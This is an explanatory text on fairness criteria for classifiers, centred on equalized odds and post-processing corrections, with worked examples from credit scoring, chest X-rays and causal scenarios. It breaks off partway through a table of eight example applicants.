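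The formula assumes that, within each combination of predicted group and outcome, the number of people the classifier accepts and the number it rejects are each at least as large as the number the predictor wrongly put into that group. In the example, the smallest of these counts is 8 and the number of mistakes is 2, so the assumption holds. An auditor can check this without knowing anyone's true group, which is an advantage over earlier methods that relied on untestable independence assumptions. The method also requires both datasets to come from the same population, which is harder to check. A group predictor trained in one hospital may well do worse in another.

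If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, the classifier with the smallest worst case is the one that equalizes the TPRs and FPRs of the predicted groups. Its worst case is still above zero because the predictor still makes mistakes. For the 200 applicants, it would still be 0.14 for the TPR. If one kind of mistake is more common, equalizing the predicted groups lets the true difference extend further on one side of zero than on the other. The best classifier then has a deliberate difference between the predicted groups that centers the range of possible true differences on zero.

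To get there, they adjust an existing classifier by randomizing some of its decisions. A small optimization problem picks four probabilities, one for each combination of predicted group and original label, so as to lose as little accuracy as possible while keeping the worst case at its minimum. (In the printed version of this problem two signs differ from those in the theorem. The theorem's are the correct ones.)

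They tested the method on simulated data, soccer players' wages, census data and CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. In one simulation, the group predictor was wrong 4% of the time, always in the same direction. Equalizing the predicted groups made the worst-case FPR difference larger than with no correction, while their method reduced it. In the California census data, the assumption failed for the FPR because the classifier accepted too few people with outcome 0, so they could bound only the TPR.

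On CheXpert, the classifier detects any abnormality and the group is sex, which a second network predicts from the X-ray with an error of 2.3%. The measured TPRs of the two predicted groups are 0.80 and 0.78, but the true difference could be as large as about 0.10. The correction lowers this bound to about 0.06, with a small loss of accuracy. Because CheXpert records sex, the true differences could also be computed, and they were lower after simply equalizing the rates of the predicted groups than after the correction. The correction minimizes the largest gap consistent with the data, which may differ from the actual gap. An auditor without records of the patients' sex couldn't have known that the simpler method had worked better.

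## FICO credit scores: removing the gap after training

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and a method for achieving it. The method changes some of a trained classifier's decisions, depending on the person's group and partly at random, without changing the classifier itself. The correction for chest X-rays in the previous section is a variation on this method. They tested it on American FICO credit scores, where removing the gap would cost a lender about a fifth of the highest possible profit.

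### What a correction can reach

A derived predictor is a classifier that uses only an existing score or prediction, the group, and random draws. It never goes back to the applicant's file. If the original classifier just answers yes or no, this leaves two numbers to choose for each group:

- p₁, the probability of accepting someone whom the original classifier accepted;
- p₀, the probability of accepting someone whom it rejected.

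The group's new rates follow from these:

new TPR = p₁ × old TPR + p₀ × (1 − old TPR),

new FPR = p₁ × old FPR + p₀ × (1 − old FPR).

On a plot with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis, each group is a point, and a perfect classifier is in the top left corner. Keeping every decision leaves the group at its original point, rejecting everyone moves it to (0, 0), accepting everyone moves it to (1, 1), and reversing every decision moves it to (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). Any other choice of p₁ and p₀ gives a weighted average of these four points, so the group can reach exactly the points of the quadrilateral with those corners.

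Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where the two quadrilaterals overlap. The overlap usually contains many points, including the useless ones (0, 0) and (1, 1). Hardt and colleagues choose the point with the lowest expected loss, given the losses the decision maker assigns to false positives and false negatives. The rates and the expected loss are linear in the four probabilities, so finding this point is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly. At least one corner of the overlap is always optimal. The same approach works for three or more groups.

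Fitting the correction requires only the eight counts from the first section. Applying it to a new applicant requires the original decision and the applicant's group.

### Correcting the 200 applicants

In the example, group A is at (0.2, 0.8) and group D is at (0.3, 0.6). D's quadrilateral has the corners (0, 0), (0.3, 0.6), (1, 1) and (0.7, 0.4), and all of it lies inside A's. The overlap is therefore D's own quadrilateral. There are 70 qualified and 130 unqualified applicants in total, so if both kinds of error cost the same, the number of errors at a common point is

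70 × (1 − TPR) + 130 × FPR.

This comes to 70 at (0, 0), 67 at (0.3, 0.6), 130 at (1, 1) and 133 at (0.7, 0.4). The best common point is (0.3, 0.6), where D already is, so D's decisions stay as they are. Group A has to move there, which requires

0.8p₁ + 0.2p₀ = 0.6 and 0.2p₁ + 0.8p₀ = 0.3.

The solution is p₁ = 0.7 and p₀ = 0.2. In other words, the correction reverses 30% of A's acceptances at random and turns 20% of A's rejections into acceptances. On average, this is what happens to group A:

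| Group A | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 30 |
| Qualified and rejected | 10 | 20 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 15 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 40 | 35 |

The correction reduces the gap from 0.15 to 0 but raises the number of errors from 52 to 67 of 200. Rejecting everyone would also give a gap of 0, with 70 errors, so the correction removes nearly all of the classifier's advantage over rejecting everyone.

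The solution is one group's original point, and this isn't a coincidence. *Fairness under Competition* (2025) solves the same program and shows that the common false negative rate can be either group's original rate, depending on the false positive rates.

The random draws are hard to defend to the people involved. Twelve qualified applicants in A are rejected at random, while others with identical files are accepted. This conflicts with individual fairness, the principle of treating similar people similarly, which *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) contrasts with this kind of correction. But without random draws, the only way to bring A and D to a common point here is to accept everyone or reject everyone. Tang and Zhang (2022) found in *Attainability and Optimality* that the problem is general. A classifier that always gives the same answer for the same features can satisfy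 equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on the data, while a non-trivial randomized classifier can satisfy it under mild conditions.

### From labels to scores

Lenders usually have a score rather than just a yes or no, which gives the correction more options. Each cut-off on the score produces an FPR and a TPR for a group. As the cut-off moves from the top of the scale to the bottom, these pairs of rates trace the group's ROC curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score predicts better for a group with a higher curve.

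If the groups' ROC curves cross, the lender can choose a cut-off for each group that puts both at the crossing. But the curves might meet only at the two ends, or cross at a point that suits the lender badly. Hardt and colleagues solve this problem with randomized thresholds. Suppose that for one group a strict cut-off gives an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.5, and a lenient one gives 0.2 and 0.8. The lender accepts everyone above the strict cut-off, rejects everyone below the lenient one, and accepts a random third of the people in between. This gives an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.6, a third of the way from the strict cut-off's rates to the lenient one's.

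Choosing randomly between two cut-offs can give a group any point in the convex hull of its ROC curve, which is the area between the curve and the diagonal with any dents in the curve filled in. (Points below the diagonal are also possible but worse than guessing.) All groups can share any point where their regions overlap. At any given FPR, the highest TPR they can share is the lowest of the groups' best TPRs, so the group with the worst prediction limits it.

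If one group's curve lies below all the others, that group can keep a single cut-off and every other group needs random decisions. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) uses the same geometry, searching these hulls directly for good combinations of rates.

Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy than equalized odds because it only requires the groups to have the same true positive rate (TPR). Each group can stay on its own ROC curve and use one fixed cut-off, usually without randomized decisions. The lender only has to search for the best common TPR.

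### The credit study

The scores came from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Federal Reserve staff obtained the credit records of 301,536 people, as of June 2003, from the credit-reporting agency TransUnion. About a fifth of the sample had no score. Hardt and colleagues call the scores FICO scores, but they are TransRisk scores from TransUnion's own model. The data on race came from applications for Social Security cards. Until 1981 the form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other", so for many older people the staff used a statistical model to estimate which of the later categories they would have chosen.

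Average scores differ greatly between groups. On a scale where 50 is the national median, the Federal Reserve reports means of 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. Hardt and colleagues worked with these four groups. They needed only each group's size, its score distribution and its default rate at each score, not individual records.

A person counted as defaulting if they were at least 90 days late on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The Federal Reserve's measure, which also includes public records and new debts in collection, classed 28% of people as bad risks. Outcome 1 means not defaulting, so the TPR is the share of non-defaulters who get a loan. The imagined lender makes money on people with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to the cut-off of 620 that was common for prime-rate loans.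 A loan to a defaulter then costs the lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as turning away a non-defaulter.

They compared five lending rules:

| Rule | Cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | each group's own break-even score | 100% |
| Race-blind | one for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | one per group, equal TPRs | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | two per group, random decisions in between | 80.2% |
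| Demographic parity | one per group, equal acceptance rates | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule costs the lender almost no profit, but under it Black non-defaulters are much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian ones. Under demographic parity, Black non-defaulters are more likely to get a loan than the other two groups.

The lender loses 19.8% of the profit under equalized odds but only 7.2% under equal opportunity, because the score predicts best for white people, whose ROC curve is the highest. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use that better prediction to turn down white defaulters. Equalized odds rules this out because white defaulters would then get loans at a lower rate than other defaulters. Every group has to be at a point that the worst-predicted group can also reach, so the lender in effect discards information about everyone else. Hardt and colleagues note that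 lending also becomes more cautious, which makes it slightly harder for non-defaulters of all groups to get loans.

The example with 200 applicants shows the same thing on a small scale. Randomly reversing a quarter of A's acceptances is enough to satisfy equal opportunity alone. It brings A's TPR to 0.6 and its FPR to 0.15, and adds 7.5 errors on average. Equalized odds adds 15 because it also requires raising A's FPR to 0.3, which means accepting more of A's unqualified applicants only because D's are accepted at that rate.

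The profit shares are best taken as an illustration. They apply to a break-even point of 82% and would change with a different one. A person with an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account has only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues measured default on any account partly because it shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly.

A U.S. lender would also have trouble using any of the five rules except the race-blind one, because the others require knowing the applicant's race. According to the Federal Reserve, the law excludes race from credit-scoring models and generally forbids lenders to ask about it except on mortgage applications.

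### Does this only make one group worse off?

The correction changed no decisions in group D. It closed the gap entirely by treating group A worse, which philosophers call levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down is common in fair machine learning and rarely justified.

Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients. The hospital can reduce these misses by moving Black patients whose risk is uncertain from "low risk" to "high risk", though this leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, further changes would cause too many false alarms. If the TPRs still differ, many fairness methods close the rest of the gap by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This leaves more white patients with undetected cancers and doesn't help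 any Black patients.

According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, this happens because a criterion such as equal opportunity requires equal rates without specifying how high they should be. Developers then choose the most accurate classifier among those with equal rates. Changing decisions on uncertain cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases, so the better-served group's rate falls while the other's rises. When they ran Fairlearn's introductory example with three different criteria, all three produced this pattern.

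The alternative is to raise D's TPR to A's 0.8, which is possible but expensive:

| What happens to the 200 applicants | A (FPR, TPR) | D (FPR, TPR) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6 | 52 |
| Equal opportunity, fewest errors | 0.15, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.6 | 59.5 |
| Equalized odds, fewest errors | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.6 | 67 |
| Equal opportunity, both TPRs at 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.65, 0.8 | 76 |
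| Equalized odds, both TPRs at 0.8 | 0.65, 0.8 | 0.65, 0.8 | 98.5 |

The classifier can't distinguish between applicants from D well enough to do better. Its decisions contain no more information about them, so the only way to accept more qualified people from D is to accept a random share of all those it rejected.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would require minimum rates for every group instead of equal rates. Suppose every group must have a TPR of at least 0.7. Accepting a quarter of D's rejected applicants meets this requirement with 64 errors, fewer than under equalized odds, and changes nothing for A. But it raises D's FPR to 0.475, so the half-sum gap grows from 0.15 to about 0.19, and the policy looks less fair by this measure.

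There are other ways to rule out levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equality only if no group ends up worse off than it would be without a fairness requirement. (The text has "better off", but this must be a slip, since the condition is meant to prevent levelling down.) *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) finds that giving fairness more weight can lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate under an egalitarian criterion, but never lowers any group's rate under a Rawlsian one.

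Levelling down also happens outside simulations. Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as jobs to comply with a legal settlement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced disparities by the settlement's measures but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. Meta's system doesn't use equalized odds, but the settlement had the same weakness of measuring only differences between groups.

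Hardt and colleagues answer that the additional errors cost the lender money, which gives it a reason to collect better data on D. This incentive is strong in the example. If better data brought D's rates to 0.8 and 0.2, the same as A's, the lender's errors under equalized odds would fall from 67 to 40. A lender with no fairness requirement that only wants to minimize errors would reject everyone in D, because that makes 20 errors and the classifier makes 32. Better data would also lead to 20 errors in D, so this lender has no reason to pay for it.

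Whether equalized odds levels down depends on what it is compared with. D gains nothing relative to the original classifier, but if the lender would otherwise reject all of D, equalized odds gets 12 of D's 20 qualified applicants accepted.

Still, the correction hurts qualified applicants in A as well as the lender, and those applicants can't improve the data on D. Hardt and colleagues also advise using the correction only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. By then the incentive can't achieve anything more, but the random reversals continue. The argument therefore supports holding lenders to equalized odds better than it supports correcting a classifier nobody can improve.

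### When correcting afterwards is the best one can do

A lender might avoid much of this loss by aiming for equalized odds during training, but Hardt and colleagues proved that this gains nothing if the score is good enough.

The Bayes-optimal score is the true probability of outcome 1 given a person's features and group. If 70% of people with the same features and group would repay, each of them has a score of 0.7. The theorem is that for any loss, some derived predictor based on this score and the group does at least as well as every other classifier that satisfies equalized odds, including those that use all the features.

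The proof starts with any classifier that satisfies equalized odds and replaces each applicant's decision with that of another person, drawn at random from those with the same group and the same Bayes-optimal score. The new classifier is a derived predictor, since it uses only the score, the group and a random draw. Everyone with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of repaying, whatever else is in their files, so reassigning decisions this way doesn't change how often repayers and defaulters are accepted. The new classifier therefore has the same TPR, FPR and expected loss as the old one. The same argument works for any oblivious criterion, including equal opportunity and demographic parity.

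No real score is exactly Bayes-optimal, so they also bounded the damage from an imperfect one. Call the score at hand R and the Bayes-optimal score R*. The bound uses the conditional Kolmogorov distance between them:

d(R, R*) = the largest value, over all groups g, outcomes y and cut-offs t, of |Pr(R > t | G = g, Y = y) − Pr(R* > t | G = g, Y = y)|.

To find it, apply the same cut-off to both scores, compare the TPRs and FPRs in each group, and take the largest difference that occurs at any cut-off. If no error costs more than 1, there is a derived predictor based on R that satisfies equalized odds and has

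expected loss ≤ (lowest expected loss possible under equalized odds) + 2√2 × d(R, R*).

If the rates never differ by more than 0.02, for example, the corrected classifier makes at most 5.7 more errors per 100 people than the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected classifier may still perform poorly, or much worse than the original.

### When it can fail badly

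*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how much depends on having such a score. Here is its example with numbers filled in. Half of all applicants would repay. Group B makes up 90% of those who would repay, and group C makes up 90% of those who wouldn't. The only other feature is whether the applicant repaid an earlier loan, which matches the actual outcome for 80% of people in each group.

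The most accurate yes-or-no classifier accepts everyone in B and rejects everyone in C. It ignores the earlier loan, because the group is the stronger clue even when the two disagree, and it's wrong 10% of the time. Since its answer is the same for everyone in a group, a predictor derived from it can satisfy equalized odds only by accepting everyone with the same probability, which means 50% errors. Accepting the people who repaid their earlier loan would also satisfy equalized odds, with only 20% errors.

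This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, which is about scores. The Bayes-optimal score still contains the information about the earlier loan:

| | Repaid earlier loan | Didn't repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group B | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group C | 0.31 | 0.03 |

With a cut-off of 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, the lender accepts exactly the people who repaid and reaches the 20%. Turning the score into a label before correcting it had discarded the information needed to do this.

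A score doesn't always help, though. In their second example, the developer trains a linear model that may use only one feature, to keep the model simple. Training picks the group, so the score has just two values and again leaves out the earlier loan. The correction produces a constant prediction with a mean squared error of 0.25, while a one-feature model that used the earlier loan would have satisfied equalized odds with an error of 0.16. Restrictions like this are normal because developers have limited data, and Woodworth and colleagues point out that in general nobody can learn the Bayes-optimal score from a finite sample.

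The theorem applies when a developer's score is close to the true probabilities. The counterexamples involve a developer who has only labels, or whose model was too restricted to pick up the relevant features. Tang and Zhang also proved that training on all the available features with the constraint never does worse than correcting a yes-or-no classifier after training, and may do better.

Woodworth and colleagues recommend doing both. The developer splits the data in half, trains a classifier on the first half while keeping its gap on those data below a small limit, and uses the second half to correct whatever gap remains. The correction then adds little error, because a classifier with a maximum gap of α can reach a gap of zero while its error rate rises by at most α. (For the 200 applicants, the maximum gap was 0.2 and the error rate rose by 0.075.) Training alone wouldn't be enough, because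 a complicated model can have a small gap on the training data and a larger one in the population. The correction generalizes much better because it has only four probabilities to estimate.

The first step is computationally intractable for almost any interesting type of model, so the proposed alternative is a weaker criterion that constrains only the correlations between prediction, group and outcome. For linear models trained on squared error, correcting the best model after training is optimal under this criterion.

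### What happens on real data

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives evidence on how often the counterexamples matter. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on census surveys and other tabular data, using 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods. In each of their 11 comparisons, they took the most accurate model and corrected it. The corrected model matched or beat all the others, both at a gap of zero and at intermediate gaps. The section on census income data discusses the intermediate gaps.

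Earlier papers had often found the correction inferior to other methods, which Cruz and Hardt attribute to two mistakes. One is comparing a correction that removes the gap completely with methods that only reduce it. The other is starting from different models, so that a new method can look fairer only because its underlying score is better. To measure how good each model's underlying score is, they "unprocess" the model by choosing the cut-offs for each group that maximize accuracy without a fairness constraint.

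They conclude that Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples didn't arise in these data, probably because modern methods for tabular data produce scores close to the Bayes-optimal one. That seems right for large tables, but they didn't test images or text. The advice to train without regard to fairness and correct afterwards also needs a small qualification, because in three of the five main census tasks the most accurate underlying score came from a model trained with a fairness method.

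The correction also works when developers can't use the original records. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic tables, generated to protect the privacy of the people in the real data, and compared fairness methods applied before, during and after training. Methods applied after training reduced disparities the most. The equalized-odds correction gave consistent results at every level of privacy protection, while a variant designed to preserve calibration as well was the least predictable of the three corrections tested.

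## Two scoring situations that the criterion cannot tell apart

The correction in the last section treats people with the same credit score differently because of their race. Whether that is reasonable seems to depend on why the scores differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations in which the scores arise in very different ways but have exactly the same statistics. Equalized odds and every other oblivious test give the same result for both.

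### A language and an income

In both scenarios a lender wants to predict repayment, and groups A and D each make up half of the applicants. The variable G is 1 for group A and −1 for group D, and the variable Y is 1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who wouldn't.

In Scenario I, the lender knows what language an applicant speaks at home (X₁) and has a summary of their past financial activity (X₂). The language reveals the group and has no other connection to repayment. The financial record depends on the group only through the outcome, so among people who would repay, the records of A and D look alike.

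In Scenario II, the lender knows the applicant's income (X₃). People in A tend to earn more, but income directly determines the chance of repayment, so the applicant's group adds no further information about repayment.

| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| What the group affects directly | Outcome: Pr(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2G)) | Income: a mix of two bell curves, centered on G + 1 and G − 1 |
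| What follows from that | Record: X₂ = Y + noise | Outcome: Pr(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X₃)) |
| Stand-in for the group | Language: X₁ = G | None |
| Optimal score | X₁ + X₂ | X₃ |
| Optimal equalized-odds score | X₂ | X₃ − G |

The noise and both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1. In Scenario I, 88% of A and 12% of D would repay, and Scenario II uses the same percentages as the weights of its bell curves.

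In Scenario I, X₁ + X₂ is the optimal score because the chance of repayment rises with it. Before the lender looks at the record, the odds of repayment are e^(2G). A record of x multiplies these odds by the ratio of two bell curves, one centered on 1 and the other on −1, which simplifies to e^(2x). The odds are then e^(2(G + x)), so the chance of repayment rises with G + X₂, and X₁ equals G. A score that has to satisfy equalized odds can use only X₂, because using X₁ (language) would introduce a difference between the groups among people with the same outcome.

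In Scenario II, the odds of repayment are e^(2X₃) by construction, so income is the optimal score. This score violates equalized odds because repayers in A earn more than repayers in D.

### Why the statistics are identical

Call the optimal score R*. Three facts determine the joint distribution of group, score and outcome, and all three are the same in both scenarios:

- **The size of the groups.** Each has half of the applicants.
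- **The scores within each group.** In Scenario I, R* = G + Y + noise. For group A this gives a bell curve centered on 2 for the 88% who would repay and one centered on 0 for the other 12%. Incomes in Scenario II have exactly this distribution, and the same holds for D with centers of 0 and −2.
- **The outcome at each score.** The odds of repayment are e^(2R*) in both scenarios, whichever group the applicant belongs to.

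The equalized-odds score is R* − G in both scenarios, so including it can't create a difference between them. Subtracting G in Scenario I leaves X₂, which satisfies equalized odds, so subtracting G from income in Scenario II also gives a score that satisfies it.

If the lender accepts everyone with a score above 0, the rates in either scenario are:

| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, optimal score | 0.977 | 0.500 |
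| FPR, optimal score | 0.500 | 0.023 |
| TPR, equalized-odds score | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| FPR, equalized-odds score | 0.159 | 0.159 |

The optimal score gets 92% of decisions right and has a gap of 0.477. The equalized-odds score gets 84% right and has no gap.

Other oblivious criteria can't tell the two scenarios apart either. At any value of R*, members of both groups are equally likely to repay, so R* passes Northpointe's kind of test in both scenarios. It fails ProPublica's kind of test and demographic parity in both. Hardt and colleagues point out that passing Northpointe's kind of test shows how fully a score uses the group for prediction, and gives no protection against discrimination.

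### Profiling or a pay slip

An applicant from A with an optimal score of 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying, and one from D with an optimal score of −0.5 has a 27% chance, so a lender using R* accepts the applicant from A. Under equalized odds, their scores become −0.5 and 0.5 respectively, and the lender accepts the applicant from D instead.

In Scenario I, the applicant from A has the worse financial record, −0.5 against 0.5. The optimal score puts this applicant ahead only because of the language spoken at home. Hardt and colleagues say such a score seems to be "profiling", and equalized odds rules it out.

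In Scenario II, with the same numbers, the applicant from A earns more. The lender never used group membership, but equalized odds requires using it. The income cut-off becomes 1 for A and −1 for D, so the lender turns down people from A with up to an 88% chance of repaying and accepts people from D with as little as a 12% chance. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination" and compare it to affirmative action.

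(These reversals also happen in Scenario I, with the same probabilities. They look more acceptable there because the applicant from A owes the higher probability to other members of the group.)

They defend the adjustment by arguing that an uncertain score tends to be more closely tied to the group than the outcome is. That is true here, where the correlation with the group is 0.76 for the outcome and 0.83 for R*. The adjustment shifts the burden of this uncertainty from the applicants to the lender. But it also lowers the score's correlation with the group to 0.54, well below the outcome's, so it removes much more than the excess.

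### Seeing the features isn't enough

Even with the lender's data for X₁, X₂ and X₃, an auditor who doesn't know what the columns mean can't determine whether X₃ is an income or a total that someone computed from a language and a financial record. In both scenarios X₃ = X₁ + X₂, and the whole table has the same distribution.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a theorem about all *observational* criteria, which depend only on the joint distribution of features, group, outcome and prediction. The paper describes each scenario with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A feature is "resolving" if the group influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A score shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from the group to the score without passing through a resolving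 feature.

One example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women applied to more competitive departments, and their rate was slightly higher than men's once adjusted for department. Someone who treats the choice of department as resolving would therefore not object to the overall difference. Likewise, if income is resolving, the optimal score in Scenario II shows no unresolved discrimination, while in Scenario I group membership affects the score through language. The theorem is that no observational criterion can in general detect this difference, either for the optimal score or for the optimal equalized-odds score.

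The exact match relies on a coincidence, since the two graphs would normally produce different patterns of independence. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors. In Scenario I, for instance, the optimal score contains all the information that the group provides about repayment, which is why the score behaves like income. The ambiguity also remains without the coincidence, because if the group may influence both the feature and the outcome, any joint distribution of the three can arise whether the feature causes the outcome or the outcome causes the feature.

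### What a list of permitted features adds

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that the law sometimes excuses a disparity. The US Equal Pay Act allows pay differences between men and women that merit or seniority explains, and employers can defend a hiring requirement as a business necessity, with weightlifting ability for firefighters as one of the paper's examples. But in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court rejected aptitude tests that weren't related to the job.

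They therefore divide features into critical ones, whose disparities are exempt, and general ones, which a model may use only if they don't add disparity of their own. (Why use general features at all? If 60% of applicants pass the critical test and the employer can interview only 10%, something else has to narrow the field.)

A simple check is to compare people who have the same values of the critical features and ask whether the decision still depends on the group. This separates the lender's two scenarios:

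| | Critical feature | Optimal score | Equalized-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario I | Financial record | Fails: 2 points higher for A at the same record | Passes |
| Scenario II | Income | Passes | Fails: 2 points lower for A at the same income |

The statistics are still identical, so the different verdicts come entirely from someone's judgment about what a lender may consider. Dutta and colleagues want lawyers and social scientists to help make that judgment. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes *justifiable fairness*, which also requires the user to list admissible features but doesn't require a causal graph.

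Comparing people with the same critical features can still give a false alarm. Suppose ability is either 0 or 1, and a coding test measures it correctly except that it adds a point for everyone in A. The employer ignores the test and hires according to a review of code samples, which measures ability correctly. Among people with a test score of 1, those from A have ability 0 and those from D have ability 1, so the employer hires everyone from D and no one from A. The comparison shows a disparity even though group membership had no effect on the decisions.

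Dutta and colleagues prove that no observational measure can avoid all such errors. To see why, suppose that half of each group scores high on a coding test, and an employer hires the high scorers from D and the low scorers from A. Here are two explanations:

| Group | Test score | Decision | Ability, if the test is reversed for A | Ability, if the test is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Low | Reject | Low | Low |
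| D | High | Hire | High | High |
| A | Low | Hire | High | Low |
| A | High | Reject | Low | High |

If the test is reversed for A, the employer has seen through it and hires exactly the able people. If the test is right, the employer hires the able people from D and the less able ones from A. The first three columns are the same either way, and listing the test as critical doesn't change them. Someone has to know how the test scores came about. (The half of each group that gets hired also satisfies demographic parity, so that criterion misses the problem as well.)

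Dutta and colleagues first ask whether a decision would change if the person's group changed but everything the group doesn't cause, such as ability, stayed the same. Their own measure counts only the part of the group's influence that the critical features can't account for, so it is zero if the group affects the decision only through an honest use of those features. Computing it requires a complete causal model, which auditors rarely have. They also offer approximations based on observational data, each with known cases it misses. One never gives a false positive when the group has no influence, but it would miss the employer who hires less able people from A.

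### A perfect predictor of biased labels

Dutta and colleagues also use critical features to show what happens when the recorded outcomes are unfair. In their example, a coding test measures ability correctly, but an aptitude test gives members of group A an extra point. Past employers approved applicants whose total on the two tests exceeded 0.5, and the developer trains a classifier on those decisions.

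Suppose coding ability and knowledge both follow standard normal distributions in each group. The groups are equally qualified, but because of the extra point, past employers approved 64% of A and 36% of D. A classifier that reproduces these decisions perfectly has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds while repeating the employers' bias in full.

It gets worse if someone builds a better classifier. Say an applicant is actually qualified if the total *without* the extra point is above 0, which is true of half of each group:

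| Classifier | Gap measured against past decisions | Gap measured against actual qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces past decisions perfectly | 0 | 0.28 |
| Identifies qualified people perfectly | 0.22 | 0 |

An auditor with only the historical labels would approve the biased classifier and object to the fair one.

In a simulation, Dutta and colleagues trained a neural network to decide who sees an ad for a reporter's job. The critical feature was a score for writing samples, but the historical labels also favored people who browsed English-language websites, which native speakers did more. The network reproduced the labels with about 99% accuracy. Even a large penalty for violating equalized odds barely changed the disparity that the writing score couldn't account for. Penalties based on the critical feature reduced that disparity with less loss of accuracy than a penalty based on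 demographic parity.

Biased labels, such as rearrest in the COMPAS data, are a problem for supervised learning generally. Hardt and colleagues accept that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased, and they call for scrutiny by domain experts. But equalized odds judges the classifier against the same labels used to train it, so it can't detect bias the classifier learned from them. Demographic parity would at least have shown the difference between 64% and 36%.

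### A reason to look further

Hardt and colleagues conclude from their two scenarios that neither satisfying nor violating equalized odds is enough to prove whether a classifier is fair. They present the criterion as a way to discover and measure "potential concerns that require further scrutiny", and they think resolving such concerns requires investigating the particular case.

Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, go further and call equalized odds "ultimately misleading". They argue that many intuitions about fairness concern the information behind a prediction, which an oblivious criterion ignores. The two scenarios support that argument, but they also count against calibration and demographic parity, which can't tell the scenarios apart either. Rejecting equalized odds in particular also requires the infra-marginality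 objection from the COMPAS debate, which Baer and colleagues endorse.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) warns that observational criteria can lead to wrong conclusions, but acknowledges that they have the practical advantage of translating easily into statistical tests. Finding out whether the lender's gap of 0.477 comes from language or income, however, requires knowing what goes into the score. ProPublica couldn't find this out for COMPAS because, as Baer and colleagues note, it had neither the exact features nor the algorithm's specification.

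## Eight applicants and two features: the worst and best gap a feature set allows

Someone who knows which features a lender holds can work out the largest gap the lender could produce on purpose and the smallest gap it could reach if it meant well. Lechner and colleagues study both limits, and they use two populations of eight people to show that examining the features one at a time doesn't reveal either.

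### Three decision makers

Suppose a regulator, or whoever manages the data, decides which features a lender may see. How the lender uses them depends on its aim, and Lechner and colleagues distinguish three. A malicious lender wants to discriminate against one group and doesn't care about accuracy. An accuracy-driven lender wants as few errors as possible and ignores fairness. A fairness-driven lender wants a small gap but also needs reasonably accurate decisions.

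The features a lender may use are the *feature set*. Two people are in the same *cell* if they have the same value on every feature in the set. A lender who doesn't use random draws has to treat everyone in a cell alike, so building a classifier means choosing which cells to accept. Two yes-or-no features give at most four cells, and therefore at most 16 classifiers.

Two numbers describe what a feature set allows:

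- The **worst-case gap** is the largest gap of any classifier on the feature set. This is what a malicious lender could do.
- The **best case** is the smallest gap of any classifier on the feature set whose error rate stays within a stated limit. This is what a fairness-driven lender could do.

Without the error limit, the best-case gap would be zero for every feature set, since a lender can always reject everyone. In the running example, a limit of 35% or more would have the same effect, because rejecting all 200 applicants causes 70 errors.

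### Two harmless features that reveal the group

Here are the eight people. Features 1 and 2a belong to the first example, and feature 2b replaces 2a in the second.

| Person | Group | Qualified | Feature 1 | Feature 2a | Feature 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | A | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | A | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | D | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x4 | D | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x5 | A | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
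| x6 | A | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x7 | D | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x8 | D | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |

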